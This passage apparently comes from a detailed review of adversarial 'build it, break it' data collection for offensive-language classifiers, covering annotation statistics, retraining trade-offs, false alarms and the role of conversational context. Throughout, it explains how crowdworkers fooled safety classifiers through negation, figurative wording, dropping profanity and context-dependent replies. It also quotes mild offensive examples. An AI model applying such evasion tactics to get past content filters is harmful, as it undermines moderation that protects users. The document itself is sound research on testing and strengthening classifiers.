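Dinan and colleagues drew 100 messages from the standard collection and 100 from round 1 of the adversarial collection. Annotators labeled the messages without knowing which collection each came from. The paper doesn't give the number of annotators or how often they agreed. This matters little for profanity, but it matters more for whether a message "requires world knowledge", which is a judgment call. Waseem and colleagues warn that implicit abuse is considerably harder to annotate than explicit abuse.

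With only 100 messages in each group, some differences will arise by chance. If the two collections really had the same share of some property, the difference between the samples would stay within this margin about 95% of the time:

margin = 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / 100)

Here p is the average of the two shares. For negation, the shares are 12% and 23%, so p is 0.175 and the margin is 10.5 percentage points. The table applies the formula to all six properties.

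| Property | Standard | Adversarial, round 1 | Difference (points) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 13% | 0% | −13 | 6.8 |
| Other offending words, such as "idiot" | 12% | 5% | −7 | 7.7 |
| Negation | 12% | 23% | +11 | 10.5 |
| Figurative language | 11% | 19% | +8 | 9.9 |
| Requires world knowledge | 8% | 14% | +6 | 8.7 |
| Sarcasm | 3% | 6% | +3 | 5.7 |

Only the drop in profanity is well outside its margin of error. The rise in negation is almost certainly real, although it barely exceeds its margin, which is weak evidence when there are six comparisons. The automatic count covers far more messages and also shows a rise. The word "not" appears in 2.8% of the 3,000 standard messages and 5.8% of the 1,000 from round 1, a gap of 3 points with a margin of 1.3.

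Each of the other four differences could be due to chance. But figurative language, world knowledge and sarcasm all became more common, and together they are stronger evidence of a change than any one alone. If no message had more than one of these properties, their combined share rose from 22% to 39%, and that 17-point rise would be outside its margin of error of about 13 points. Sarcasm often relies on world knowledge, so some messages probably had both, and the true combined shares are likely to be lower.

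Dinan and colleagues give some mild examples. The phrase "snakes hiding in the grass" contains no offensive word, so a reader has to understand the whole sentence to see the insult. Other messages referred to eating cats. To recognize those as offensive, a reader has to know that many cultures object to it.

Messages like these are scarce in ordinary datasets. Wiegand and colleagues hand-sorted 500 abusive posts from each of five datasets, choosing only posts in which their lexicon found no abusive word. On average, 1.8% were euphemisms, 0.4% were insulting comparisons and 0.4% were sarcastic. Sarcasm made up 6% of the round 1 sample. The two sets of categories don't match exactly, but adversarial collection seems to produce kinds of offense that researchers seldom find by gathering posts from the web.

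The shares of adversarial messages with each of the six properties add up to 67%, so at least 33% of those messages had none of the properties. We can't tell from the annotation what made them offensive or why A0 missed them. A0 may have missed some only because the workers applied a stricter standard than the one it had learned.

Most of the standard messages were also implicit by the word-based test, since at most 25% contained profanity or another offending word. In the Wikipedia data, the lexicon found an abusive word in about 77% of the abusive comments. This comparison is rough because annotators and a lexicon may count different words, but it helps explain why A0 did so badly on messages from people who weren't trying to fool it.

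### Less bullying

The annotators also sorted the messages by kind of offense, and a message could belong to more than one category. Bullying fell from 60% of the standard sample to 28% of the adversarial one. This is the largest difference in the annotation, and more than twice its margin of 13.8 points.

The share of messages that targeted a protected class (a group that anti-discrimination law covers, such as a religion or an ethnicity) rose from 16% to 25%. Dinan and colleagues point out this increase, but the 9-point rise is within the 11.2-point margin. If the increase is real, a classifier trained on many such messages may learn to label any mention of the targeted group as offensive. Sexual messages rose from 8% to 14%, violent ones rose from 10% to 15%, and messages about other groups fell from 18% to 16%, but chance could explain all three changes.

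A likely reason for the drop in bullying is that the Wikipedia data came from a study of personal attacks. A0 was trained on thousands of comments in which one editor insulted another, so it probably caught direct insults to the reader best.

The change may also have made the labels less reliable. Waseem and colleagues cite a study in which annotators reached 93% agreement on cyberbullying, and suggest agreement is high because the victim is identifiable. They report lower agreement for hate speech and offensive language in general. The adversarial messages therefore contained less of the material that people find easiest to judge.

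### From round to round

For rounds 2 and 3, Dinan and colleagues report how many messages contain a word from a public list of English obscenities, how many contain "not," and how long the messages are. They did not hand-annotate any messages from those rounds.

| Messages | With profanity | With "not" | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, all three batches | 18.2% | 2.8% | 48.6 |
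| Adversarial, round 1 | 2.6% | 5.8% | 53.7 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 1.5% | 5.5% | 44.5 |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 1.2% | 9.8% | 45.7 |

Almost all of the drop in profanity had happened by round 1. Standard messages contained profanity seven times as often as round 1 messages, where it appeared in 26 messages in 1,000. By round 3 it appeared in 12 in 1,000, a further drop of 1.4 percentage points, which is just larger than the margin of error of 1.2 points.

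Workers really did swear less in round 1. They are unlikely to have kept swearing with altered spellings that the word list missed, because the annotators would have recognized disguised obscenities, and they found no profanity in a sample of 100 messages. If more than 3% of the round's messages had contained profanity, the chance of finding none in the sample would have been below 5%. The word list's figure of 2.6% is consistent with finding none.

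By contrast, the share of messages containing "not" stayed flat from round 1 to round 2, then rose from 5.5% to 9.8% in round 3, well outside the margin of 2.3 points. This count understates how common negation was because it leaves out words such as "never" and "nobody." In both hand-annotated samples, negation was about four times as common as "not" was in the automatic count. If that ratio held in round 3, which nobody checked, nearly 40% of the messages contained a negation.

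Negation may have become more common because workers' other tricks had stopped working, or because A2 had become better at catching everything except negation. The dataset doesn't show which explanation is right, since it leaves out the failed attempts.

In the 2019 rounds, adding "not" could turn praise into an insult that the classifier missed, as in "You're not very bright." Hosseini and colleagues found the reverse error in Perspective, which rated negated insults as toxic even though they were harmless. One would expect both errors from a classifier that relies on individual words and gives too little weight to how they combine.

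Length shows no steady trend. The messages from round 1 were longer than the standard ones, while those from rounds 2 and 3 were shorter, so implying an insult doesn't seem to take more words than stating it. (The replies in the conversational round were shorter still.)

Dinan and colleagues say the messages moved from profanity toward figurative language, negation and world knowledge over the rounds, but the evidence for this is uneven. The large difference is between messages from people who were trying to beat a classifier and messages from people who weren't. After round 1, the only measured changes in wording are a small further drop in profanity and a late rise in "not." The standard classifiers missed many more messages from rounds 2 and 3 than from round 1, so something else probably changed too, but no one has shown that the later messages were more figurative or required more knowledge.

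### Implicit offense and newer models

In 2021, Wiegand and colleagues wrote that only explicit abuse could be detected reliably. Large language models can now reliably detect some kinds of implicit abuse too. Jaremko, Gromann and Wiegand (2025), in *Revisiting Implicitly Abusive Language Detection*, tested three models on three sets of sentences. The first contains negative statements about groups such as Muslims or women, the second euphemisms like "You are truly the best at doing nothing," and the third comparisons like "You behave like a toddler on acid." Each set also has harmless sentences that resemble the abusive ones, so a model can't succeed by reacting to the topic or the sentence pattern.

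OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best of the three models. The researchers showed it ten labeled examples, then asked it whether each sentence was offensive. They also trained a small statistical model to combine GPT-4's answers to several questions about each sentence. The scores below are macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the abusive and harmless classes.

| Method | Statements about groups | Euphemisms | Comparisons |
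|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier classifier | 77.7 | 75.6 | 72.9 |
| GPT-4, asked directly | 82.4 | 78.0 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4's answers combined | 86.9 | 79.5 | 75.6 |
| One human annotator | 81.8 | 78.3 | 77.6 |

GPT-4 did about as well as the human on the first two sets and slightly worse on comparisons. The human score is not a very reliable benchmark, as Jaremko and colleagues acknowledge. It compares one annotator's label, chosen at random for each sentence, with the majority vote of five. But a human score around 80 also means that people often disagree about these sentences, so no classifier can agree with everyone.

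Jokes were among the kinds of abuse that Wiegand and colleagues expected to be hardest to detect. In *Harm or Humor*, Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 English jokes, of which seven annotators judged 802 implicitly harmful and 281 explicitly harmful. In one of the implicit jokes, a man compares his wife to treasure because finding her takes a map and a shovel. GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, caught 87.9% of the implicit jokes and 90.4% of the explicit ones. Its overall accuracy of 90.3% implies that it wrongly flagged only about 8% of the safe jokes.

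GPT-5.2 now catches implicit harm in English almost as often as explicit harm. The gap was wider in Arabic, where it caught 71.9% of the implicit jokes and 85.6% of the explicit ones. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B caught only 30.5% of the implicit English jokes. The annotation rules may also have made the task easier. Sharshar and colleagues counted a joke as harmful if it had a sexual, violent, racial or similar theme that could cause discomfort, so a model could catch many of the implicit jokes by recognizing their subject.

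A newer model can still fail as A0 did if trained mostly on explicit examples. *ParsHate* (2026) presents a Persian dataset in which only 7% of the hateful messages are implicit. Two language models trained on it, LLaMA-3 and Gemma-3, reached an average F1 of 84 on explicit hate, but only 3 and 6 on implicit hate. Implicit messages made up about 31% of the hate that the LLaMA-3 model missed, compared with 22% for GPT-5. However, GPT-5 also flagged harmless metaphors as hateful, and a classifier that learns to detect hateful metaphors may also start to flag literal uses of the same words.

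Hostility phrased as a reasonable argument is still hard to detect. In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) had a language model rewrite hateful posts as calm appeals to shared values, such as public safety. All twelve systems they tested caught fewer of the rewritten posts than of the originals, and older classifiers related to BERT were among the worst. The test included no harmless posts, so it didn't measure false alarms and can't show which system is best. In a further test, three language models all caught more of the posts when given each argument's unstated premise, which they often hadn't inferred from the text alone.

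## Did retraining make the classifier harder to fool, and at what cost?

Retraining made the classifier much better at catching attacks like the ones workers had found, but it also more than doubled the number of harmless messages it flagged. Pass rates don't count false alarms, but Dinan and colleagues also ran every classifier on the same held-out test sets. The table gives the F1 scores for the offensive class.

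| Test messages | A0 | S3 | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.4 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| Standard, all batches | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial, round 1 | 0.0 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 0.0 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| Adversarial, all rounds | 0.0 | 41.8 | 40.6 | 55.5 | 67.6 |

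The zeros are by design, since each message was collected only if it fooled the classifier being scored. This applies to A0 in every round, A1 in round 2 and A2 in round 3.

These zeros also lower the combined scores in the last row, where A3 catches 195 of the 300 offensive messages and A2 catches 138. Of the 57 extra catches, 50 come from round 3, where A2 could not catch any. The other 7 come from the 200 messages in rounds 1 and 2.

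A score of zero is also partly an accident of one training run. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different classifiers. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) had workers write questions that a question-answering program would get wrong, then retrained the program on its original data with new random choices. The original BERT program had answered none of the test questions correctly, but the retrained copies got about 19% exactly right. A2 retrained in this way would probably catch some of the round 3 messages, so retraining alone might explain part of A3's gain over A2.

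### Adversarial against standard training data

The fairest comparison is between S3 and A3. Workers attacked neither in these three rounds, and both were trained on 2,400 new offensive messages. On round 3, S3 catches 8 of the 100 offensive messages and A3 catches 50. Over all three rounds, S3 has an F1 score of 41.8 and A3 has 67.6.

S3 catches 58% of the attacks in round 1, but only 20% in round 2 and 8% in round 3. The round 1 messages only had to get past A0, and training on ordinary offensive messages from crowdworkers evidently fixed much of A0's weakness. From round 2 on, attacks also had to get past a classifier trained on crowdworkers' messages, and adding more standard data helped less. Tripling the standard data, from S1 to S3, raised the share of attacks caught from 6% to 20% in round 2, but only from 7% to 8% in round 3.

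Dinan and colleagues conclude that a classifier needs adversarial training data to withstand adversarial users. The results support this for the attacks they collected, but the comparison favored A3. It had trained on 800 offensive messages from each round used in the test, perhaps written by the same workers who wrote the test messages, while S3 had trained on none of them.

A1 had no such advantage on round 3, because its training data included messages from round 1 but not from later rounds. It wasn't a target in round 3 either. It catches 22% of that round's attacks, which is better than S3 but far below A3's 50%. Most of A3's success on round 3 therefore seems to come from training on other messages from the same round.

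Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* that a test built to fool one model can be especially hard for other models built on the same pretrained network. Their evidence is stronger for algorithm-filtered tests than for tests people wrote. The adversarial tests may therefore be unfair to S3, which shares BERT and the Wikipedia comments with the classifiers under attack. A different network might have done better with the same standard data. But such unfairness can't explain why S3 does worse than A3, since A3 has even more in common with A2.

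S3 scores 88.0 on the standard test, compared with 83.7 for A3. Dinan and colleagues suggest that A3 had become too specialized in adversarial messages, but the message counts calculated from precision and recall point to a different explanation.

| Classifier | Standard offensive messages caught (of 300) | Adversarial offensive messages caught (of 300) | Safe messages flagged (of 2,700) |
|---|---|---|---|
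| A0 | 174 | 0 | 37 |
| S3 | 256 | 86 | 26 |
| A1 | 256 | 92 | 61 |
| A2 | 267 | 138 | 59 |
| A3 | 275 | 195 | 82 |

A3 catches more of the standard offensive messages than S3 does. Its F1 is lower only because it flags about three times as many safe ones. (The two tests appear to share the same safe messages, since each classifier makes the same number of false alarms on both.)

### What each fix left open

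Each retrained classifier still missed many held-back attacks from the latest round it was trained on. A1 caught 70% of those from round 1, A2 caught 57% from round 2, and A3 caught 50% from round 3.

Each of these figures is based on 100 offensive messages, so its margin of error is about ten points either way. The fall from 70% to 50% is too large to be due to chance alone, but A2 and A3 may have done equally well. One would expect a decline, because the messages in each round had to fool a better classifier than those in the round before.

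These results look worse than the pass rates because the held-back attacks include only messages that had already fooled two classifiers (or one, in round 1). The fresh attempts include every message workers sent, even blunt insults that any version would catch. A2 missed 43% of the held-back attacks from round 2 but only about 19% of the fresh attempts in round 3.

Another difference has the opposite effect. Workers in round 3 could revise a message after A2 flagged it, while workers in round 2 wrote theirs before A2 existed. Recall on held-back attacks measures how well a classifier has learned to handle a known weakness, and the pass rate measures how easily people can fool the retrained version.

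Nobody attacked A3 with single messages, so it has no comparable pass rate. About 18% of the attempts in round 3 succeeded. If A3 caught half of those and everything that A2 caught, about 9% would get through. Real workers would probably get more than that through, because they would adapt to A3.

The earlier repairs lasted. A3 catches 86% of the round 1 attacks, compared with 70% for A1, and 59% of the round 2 attacks, compared with 57% for A2. These results somewhat support training on all the rounds together instead of only the newest.

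### The cost in false alarms

The cost is easiest to see on the Wikipedia comments. The number of harmless comments that a classifier flags for every 100 offensive comments in the test is

false alarms = recall × (1 / precision − 1)

with recall as a percentage and precision as a fraction. For A3, this is 86.07 × (1 / 0.7135 − 1), or about 35.

| Classifier | Recall | Precision | False alarms per 100 offensive comments |
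|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 81.5% | 85.3% | 14 |
| S3 | 82.0% | 82.2% | 18 |
| A1 | 84.3% | 78.6% | 23 |
| A2 | 85.4% | 73.3% | 31 |
| A3 | 86.1% | 71.4% | 35 |

For every 100 offensive comments, A3 catches four or five more than A0 but also wrongly flags about 20 more harmless ones. That makes it a worse choice than A0 for moderating Wikipedia, where few people are trying to fool a classifier.

False alarms would be even more of a problem on a site with less abuse. If only 1% of comments were offensive instead of about 10%, A3 would raise roughly 375 false alarms for every 100 offensive comments, compared with about 150 for A0. Fewer than one in five of the comments A3 flagged would be offensive.

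In friendly chat, A3 flags one safe message in 33, compared with one in 73 for A0 and one in 104 for S3. A chatbot that changed the subject whenever A3 flagged a message would do so needlessly about once in a long, pleasant conversation. This may be tolerable for a chatbot, but less so for a website that deletes flagged messages.

The crowdworkers' stricter standard explains little of the increase in false alarms on Wikipedia. Some of those false alarms may be rude comments that the Wikipedia raters accepted and the crowdworkers would not have. But S3 learned the stricter standard too, and its false alarms rose only from 14 to 18.

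### Better judgment or more flagging?

A classifier can catch more offensive messages because it has become better at telling them from safe ones, or because it flags more of everything. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that also describes how people pick out faint sounds, separates these two effects with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(recall) − z(false alarm rate)

The false alarm rate is the share of safe messages that the classifier flags. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(3%) is about −1.9. Flagging more messages of both kinds raises both terms and leaves d′ roughly unchanged, while telling offensive messages from safe ones more accurately raises d′. The measure assumes that the classifier's scores for offensive and safe messages follow bell curves of equal width. Nobody has checked this for the 2019 classifiers,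 so the results are rough.

| Test messages | A0 | S3 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Standard, all batches | 2.4 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Adversarial, all rounds | not meaningful | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Adversarial, round 3 | not meaningful | 0.9 | 1.9 |

On Wikipedia comments and standard messages, A3 is no better than S3 at telling offensive text from safe text. It catches more of the offensive text only because it flags more text overall. On the adversarial messages, A3 is better than S3 at telling the two apart.

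The same model gives a rough estimate of how much each effect contributes. If the researchers had made S3 flag more readily, so that it flagged 3% of safe chat messages as A3 does, it would have caught about 46% of all the adversarial messages instead of 29%. A3 catches 65%, so readier flagging accounts for about half of the gap between them. On round 3 alone, S3 would have risen only from 8% to about 17%, compared with A3's 50%, so most of that gap comes from A3 being better at telling offensive messages from safe ones.

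A1's result on round 3 looks less impressive after this adjustment. If S3 flagged as readily as A1, it would catch about 14% of the round 3 attacks, and A1's 22% is within the margin of error of that. There is good evidence that adversarial data helps against more attacks from the same round, but only weak evidence that it helps against later rounds.

A3 probably flags more because the researchers tuned its flagging threshold for the best F1 on adversarial messages. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, worked out where such a threshold should lie. F1 can also be written as

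F1 = 2 × offensive messages caught / (messages flagged + offensive messages)

F1 is twice the number of offensive messages flagged, divided by the number of messages flagged plus the number that are offensive. Flagging one more message adds 1 to the denominator and raises the numerator, on average, by twice the probability that the message is offensive. F1 therefore rises only if that probability is more than half the current F1. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the highest F1 it can reach.

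Harder messages lower the F1 that a classifier can reach, which lowers the threshold. If the validation scores were close to the test scores, S3 would flag a message at a probability of about 44% and A3 at about 34%. Neural networks often give inaccurate probabilities, so the true thresholds may have been quite different, but A3's should still be lower. Lipton and colleagues show that a classifier that can't distinguish the two classes at all maximizes F1 by flagging everything.

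If so, a developer could recover much of the lost performance without retraining by raising A3's threshold. According to the bell-curve model, A3 would still catch about 52% of the adversarial messages if it flagged safe chat as rarely as A0 does. On Wikipedia, it would catch about 76% of the offensive comments at A0's false alarm rate, compared with A0's 82%. That gap of about six points is the part of the loss that comes from the training itself.

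### Whether the method has to cost this much

The same pattern appears in question answering, where researchers have tested adversarial collection more carefully. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions either to fool a model or without a model to fool. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests, but worse on 12 datasets from other sources, than models trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

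Kaushik and colleagues also tested the 2019 team's choice to keep only the successful attacks. They built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each and used them to train RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The table shows the share of test questions that RoBERTa answered exactly right.

| Training questions | Tested on questions that had fooled BERT | Tested on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
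| Successful attacks only | 49.2% | 67.9% |
| Random attempts, successful or not | 48.0% | 72.5% |
| Ordinary questions | 42.9% | 74.4% |

Including the failed attempts kept most of the gain on the adversarial questions and avoided most of the loss on the ordinary ones. It would also have taken little extra work in 2019, since workers in round 3 wrote four or five failed messages for every success. The benefit might be smaller for offensive language, because the failed messages were often blunt abuse of a kind already found in the Wikipedia comments.

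Another remedy is to train on both ordinary and adversarial data. When Bartolo and colleagues trained BERT only on questions written to fool it, its F1 on ordinary questions was 75.7, compared with 82.7 after training on the same number of ordinary questions. When they added the adversarial questions to a much larger ordinary set, the loss disappeared (87.1 with them and 86.9 without). *Models in the Loop* (2021) also found a slight loss on ordinary questions and suggests the same remedy. The adversarial classifiers of 2019 did worse on Wikipedia comments even though their training data still included such comments, so mixing may not be enough if developers tune the classifier only on attacks.

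Three rounds may also have been too few for A3 to overtake S3 on ordinary offensive messages. The 20-round study by Wallace and colleagues tested models on examples that experts wrote without trying to fool a model. Standard data gave the most accurate model over the first four rounds, but by the last round, the model trained on adversarial data from a regularly retrained target made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on standard data. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much to collect, but Wallace and colleagues still judged adversarial data the better value.

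## What changes when the message is a reply in a conversation?

In the first three rounds, the workers and the classifiers dealt with one message at a time. But a sentence that is harmless on its own can be cruel as a reply. Dinan and colleagues give the example of "Yes, you should definitely do it!" in reply to "Should I hurt myself?" A classifier can't detect the problem from the reply alone, so they ran a fourth round to collect replies like this.

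### The fourth round

Workers read part of a friendly chat from ConvAI2, which had supplied the safe messages in earlier rounds, and continued it with an offensive reply. They earned a point if both A0 and A3 marked the reply safe. Each session had five conversations, with two tries for each.

The researchers collected 3,000 offensive replies, as many as in the first three rounds together. They again added nine safe messages for each offensive one, this time keeping the preceding conversation. The test set has 300 offensive replies and 2,700 safe ones.

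The paper prints two of the offensive replies. In one conversation, a person says they cook on occasion but love reading more, and the worker answers, "reading the menu doesnt count." The reply suggests that menus are all the person reads, which dismisses something they have just said they love. A reader can't see the insult from the reply alone, because they have to connect "reading" to the previous message and work out what the menu implies.

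In the other conversation, the worker plays someone who once almost made it to the NBA, and the other person has just said that they work at a gas station. The worker replies, "i need to follow my dream to not work in a gas station." On its own, this mostly expresses ambition, but to a gas station employee it implies that their job is something to escape. This reply depends on the conversation less than the one about the menu does, because it demeans a kind of work no matter who is listening.

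Both replies are mild, and friends might take the menu joke as teasing. They count as offensive because the standard was what is acceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger.

The replies averaged 36.6 characters, compared with 45.7 for the messages in round 3. Dinan and colleagues think context lets people express something offensive more efficiently. That fits the menu reply, whose writer didn't have to mention books or the other person. But the workers were also adding a line to a chat of short turns, which might have kept their replies short anyway.

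Workers also used negation less. The word "not" appears in 4.9% of the replies, compared with 9.8% in round 3. The replies were only about a sixth shorter in words, so length can't explain a drop of that size. Workers seem to have relied less on negation once they could use the conversation instead.

### Why the worker score went up

The average worker score rose from 1.60 in round 3 to 2.89, even though A3 had trained on more attacks than any classifier the workers had faced before. A3 was a single-turn classifier, trained on messages without the surrounding conversation, so workers could write replies whose offensive meaning depended on the earlier messages.

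The higher score therefore shows a gap in A3. It doesn't measure how hard it is to beat a classifier that uses context, because there was no later round in which workers could attack one.

The size of the gap is uncertain because two of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Dinan and colleagues report that 76.8% of the replies got past both classifiers, but they also report a score of 2.89. Under the two-try formula that worked for the earlier rounds, a 76.8% pass rate implies a score of 4.73, and a score of 2.89 implies a pass rate of about 35%. They don't explain the mismatch. Unfinished sessions could account for it. Workers who completed an average of only about three of the five conversations would score about 2.9 at the higher pass rate. One of the figures could also be a mistake. Either way, replies passed far more often than messages in round 3, where the pass rate was 18.3%.

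If the 76.8% is right, A3 flagged 22% of the replies and A0 about 6%, a difference of 16 percentage points. In round 3, the retrained classifier flagged 64 points more than A0. Most of what the classifiers gained from three rounds of single messages did not help them detect offensive replies.

### How a classifier can take in the conversation

The researchers next tested whether a classifier could learn to use the conversation. They trained several designs on the new replies, the Wikipedia comments and the single-turn messages from both collections. Each design had two versions, one given only the reply and one also given the conversation before it.

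The simplest method is to put the conversation in front of the reply and feed BERT the whole text. BERT then has to work out for itself where the reply begins, which matters because the reply is the only part it should judge. **Segment embeddings** mark the boundary. They work like this:

1. BERT splits the text into words and pieces of words, and looks up a learned list of 768 numbers for each.
2. It adds a list of numbers that encodes the word's position in the text.
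3. It adds one of two further lists, the segment embeddings. Every word of the earlier conversation gets one of them, and every word of the reply gets the other.
4. The sums then pass through BERT's layers as usual.

For each word, then,

input = word embedding + position embedding + segment embedding

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers and position were left out. If the word embedding for "menu" is (0.2, −0.5), and the segment embedding is (0.1, 0.0) for the conversation and (−0.1, 0.3) for the reply, then "menu" enters the network as (0.3, −0.5) in the conversation and (0.1, −0.2) in the reply, so the network can learn to treat the two differently. The segment embeddings only separate the reply from everything before it, so they don't show which of the two people wrote each earlier line.

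BERT's pretraining already included this kind of input. One task was to predict whether the second of two passages actually followed the first, with segment embeddings marking which was which.

The table shows the F1 scores, averaged over five training runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Classifier | Reply only | Reply and conversation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 37.1 ± 2.6 | 23.6 ± 1.9 | −13.5 |
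| BERT without segments | 56.8 ± 1.6 | 60.5 ± 1.3 | +3.7 |
| BERT with segments | 59.0 ± 2.5 | 66.4 ± 2.2 | +7.4 |

When BERT is given only the reply, the segments have nothing to separate, so the classifiers that scored 56.8 and 59.0 are nearly identical. The 2.2-point difference gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. Adding context improves BERT's score by more than that without segments, and by much more with them.

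fastText gets worse because it averages the vectors of all the words it reads. According to *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021), the average conversation in this data has about 32 words and the average reply about 10. With lengths like these, fastText in effect computes

score = 0.76 × (conversation's average score) + 0.24 × (reply's average score) + bias

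Three quarters of the result comes from harmless small talk. The formula also shows that fastText could never use the conversation properly, because the conversation can raise or lower the total but can't change what the reply contributes. "Reading the menu doesnt count" adds the same amount whether it follows a line about loving books or one about the weather.

### How many of the replies need the conversation?

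Many of the offensive replies must be recognizable without the conversation, because BERT reached an F1 of 59.0 when it read only the reply. If the text of offensive replies didn't differ from that of safe ones, a classifier reading only the reply could do little better than flag everything, which would give an F1 of about 18.

Dinan and colleagues report F1 and weighted F1 for this test, but not precision and recall. For a test set of known size, only one set of counts fits both scores. The estimates below are rounded to the nearest ten because the scores are averages over five runs.

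| Classifier | Input | Offensive replies caught (of 300) | Safe replies flagged (of 2,700) |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | Reply only | 90 | 90 |
| fastText | Reply and conversation | 60 | 150 |
| BERT without segments | Reply only | 200 | 200 |
| BERT without segments | Reply and conversation | 180 | 110 |
| BERT with segments | Reply only | 200 | 180 |
| BERT with segments | Reply and conversation | 200 | 110 |

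When BERT is given only the reply, it catches about two thirds of the offensive ones. Adding the conversation doesn't increase that share, but BERT then wrongly flags about 40% fewer inoffensive replies. A developer could lower the flagging threshold to catch more offensive replies, giving up some of the reduction in false alarms.

The two-thirds figure may overstate how many replies a person could recognize without the conversation. Crowdworkers trying to be offensive wrote all the offensive replies, while people having a pleasant chat wrote all the safe ones, so a classifier could pick up differences in writing habits that have nothing to do with offense. The benefit of context could also be inflated. A worker who joins halfway through may continue a conversation less naturally than the person who was already in it, and BERT could detect this because its original training included identifying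 passages that don't belong together.

### The dispute over context

Dinan and colleagues concluded that offensive language in a conversation "critically depends on the dialogue context." Later studies found that context changes fewer judgments than this suggests and often does not improve classifiers.

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave 250 random comments from Wikipedia discussions to two separate groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the comment it replied to and the title of the discussion. The majority label differed between the groups for 13 comments, or 5.2%. With context, nine of these changed from non-toxic to toxic and four from toxic to non-toxic.

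They then had people label 20,000 more comments, half of them with context, and trained classifiers on the results. They measured how often a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. BERT did this 73.5% of the time, with or without the previous comment. The version with context received the two comments as a pair, much as in the 2019 design. No other way of adding context gave a clear improvement.

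This is weaker evidence against context than it seems. Of the 10,000 comments that people labeled with context, only 151 were toxic, so each test set had about 30. A moderate benefit from context could easily go unnoticed in a test that small.

The 5.2% is also a share of all 250 comments, most of which are harmless with or without context. The group with context judged 16 comments toxic, and nine of those had looked harmless to the other group, so more than half of the toxic comments were recognizable only in context. Sixteen comments are too few for a reliable estimate, and some labels would have differed anyway because different people gave them. Still, context can appear to matter rarely or often, depending on whether one counts all comments or only the toxic ones.

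In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021), the same team, with some new members, repeated the comparison on 10,000 comments from news sites. The majority label stayed the same for 94.7% of comments when raters saw the previous comment. This time, context lowered the share of raters who called a comment toxic more often (24.3% of comments) than it raised it (9.6%). For example, "Keep the hell out" sounds hostile unless the reader knows that it answers a request for a movie title.

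They also ran Perspective API on the comments with and without the preceding comment. Including it reduced errors only on comments whose rating had changed by at least 20 percentage points when people saw the context. Such comments are rare, so the benefit disappeared in the average over the whole dataset.

The most direct challenge comes from Anuchitanukul and colleagues, who trained BERT classifiers on the fourth-round replies. BERT scored 66.1 when given only the reply, about the same as the 66.4 that Dinan and colleagues had reached with the conversation. The best of five designs that used context scored 66.2. Their version of the 2019 segment design scored 62.3, so adding the conversation in this way lowered the score.

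The two sets of scores are not fully comparable. The later study's copy of the test set has about 2,170 safe replies instead of 2,700, which leaves fewer chances for false alarms. If the missing replies were typical, this alone would raise the 2019 reply-only score from 59.0 to about 62. The later study also trained on the replies alone, without the Wikipedia comments and single-turn messages, and reports one score per design, without the spread between runs. Still, the later study didn't reproduce the 7.4-point gain from 2019, which should have survived these differences if it were a stable property of the data.

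Anuchitanukul and colleagues suggest that the conversations were hard to learn from because nearly all open with a greeting. But they show individual cases where context fixed an error. In one, the reply that "snitches can get killed" sounds like a threat, but it answered a question about whether the writer had called the police on some frightening neighbors. The classifier given only the reply flagged it, while one given the conversation didn't.

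Other studies have found larger benefits. *Context Matters* (2025) tested four classification models on pairs of tweets and reported substantial improvements from using features of the tweet being answered.

### Replies chosen because they need context

These results may differ because context matters a lot for a small share of messages, so its benefit shows up only in data that contains many of them. If so, adding context should produce a large gain on a dataset made up entirely of such messages.

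Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) introduced the DiaSafety dataset in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*. It has about 11,500 pairs of a message and a reply, mostly from Reddit, with others from public datasets and chatbots. They removed replies that an existing toxicity classifier scored above a low threshold. Annotators then read each remaining reply without its context, and only those they judged safe were labeled in context. Every unsafe reply in the dataset therefore looks safe by itself, such as "Aren't you?" in answer to "You are totally a troll."

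They trained classifiers based on RoBERTa, with and without the message being answered. The scores are F1.

| Kind of unsafe reply | With context | Without context | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offends the user | 85.2 | 63.0 | 22.2 |
| Ignores a risk to the user's health | 77.2 | 59.2 | 18.0 |
| Expresses a biased opinion | 66.0 | 48.6 | 17.4 |
| Agrees with something toxic | 94.5 | 80.9 | 13.6 |
| Gives medical advice | 94.5 | 90.9 | 3.6 |
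| Average, including safe replies | 84.0 | 70.6 | 13.4 |

The average gain is nearly twice the 7.4 points of 2019. For replies that offend the user, the category closest to the 2019 task, it is three times as large. Of the replies the classifier put in that category, 46% didn't belong there without context, compared with about 18% with context. A simpler version with one classifier for all the categories also gained 12.3 points, so the result doesn't depend on the setup.

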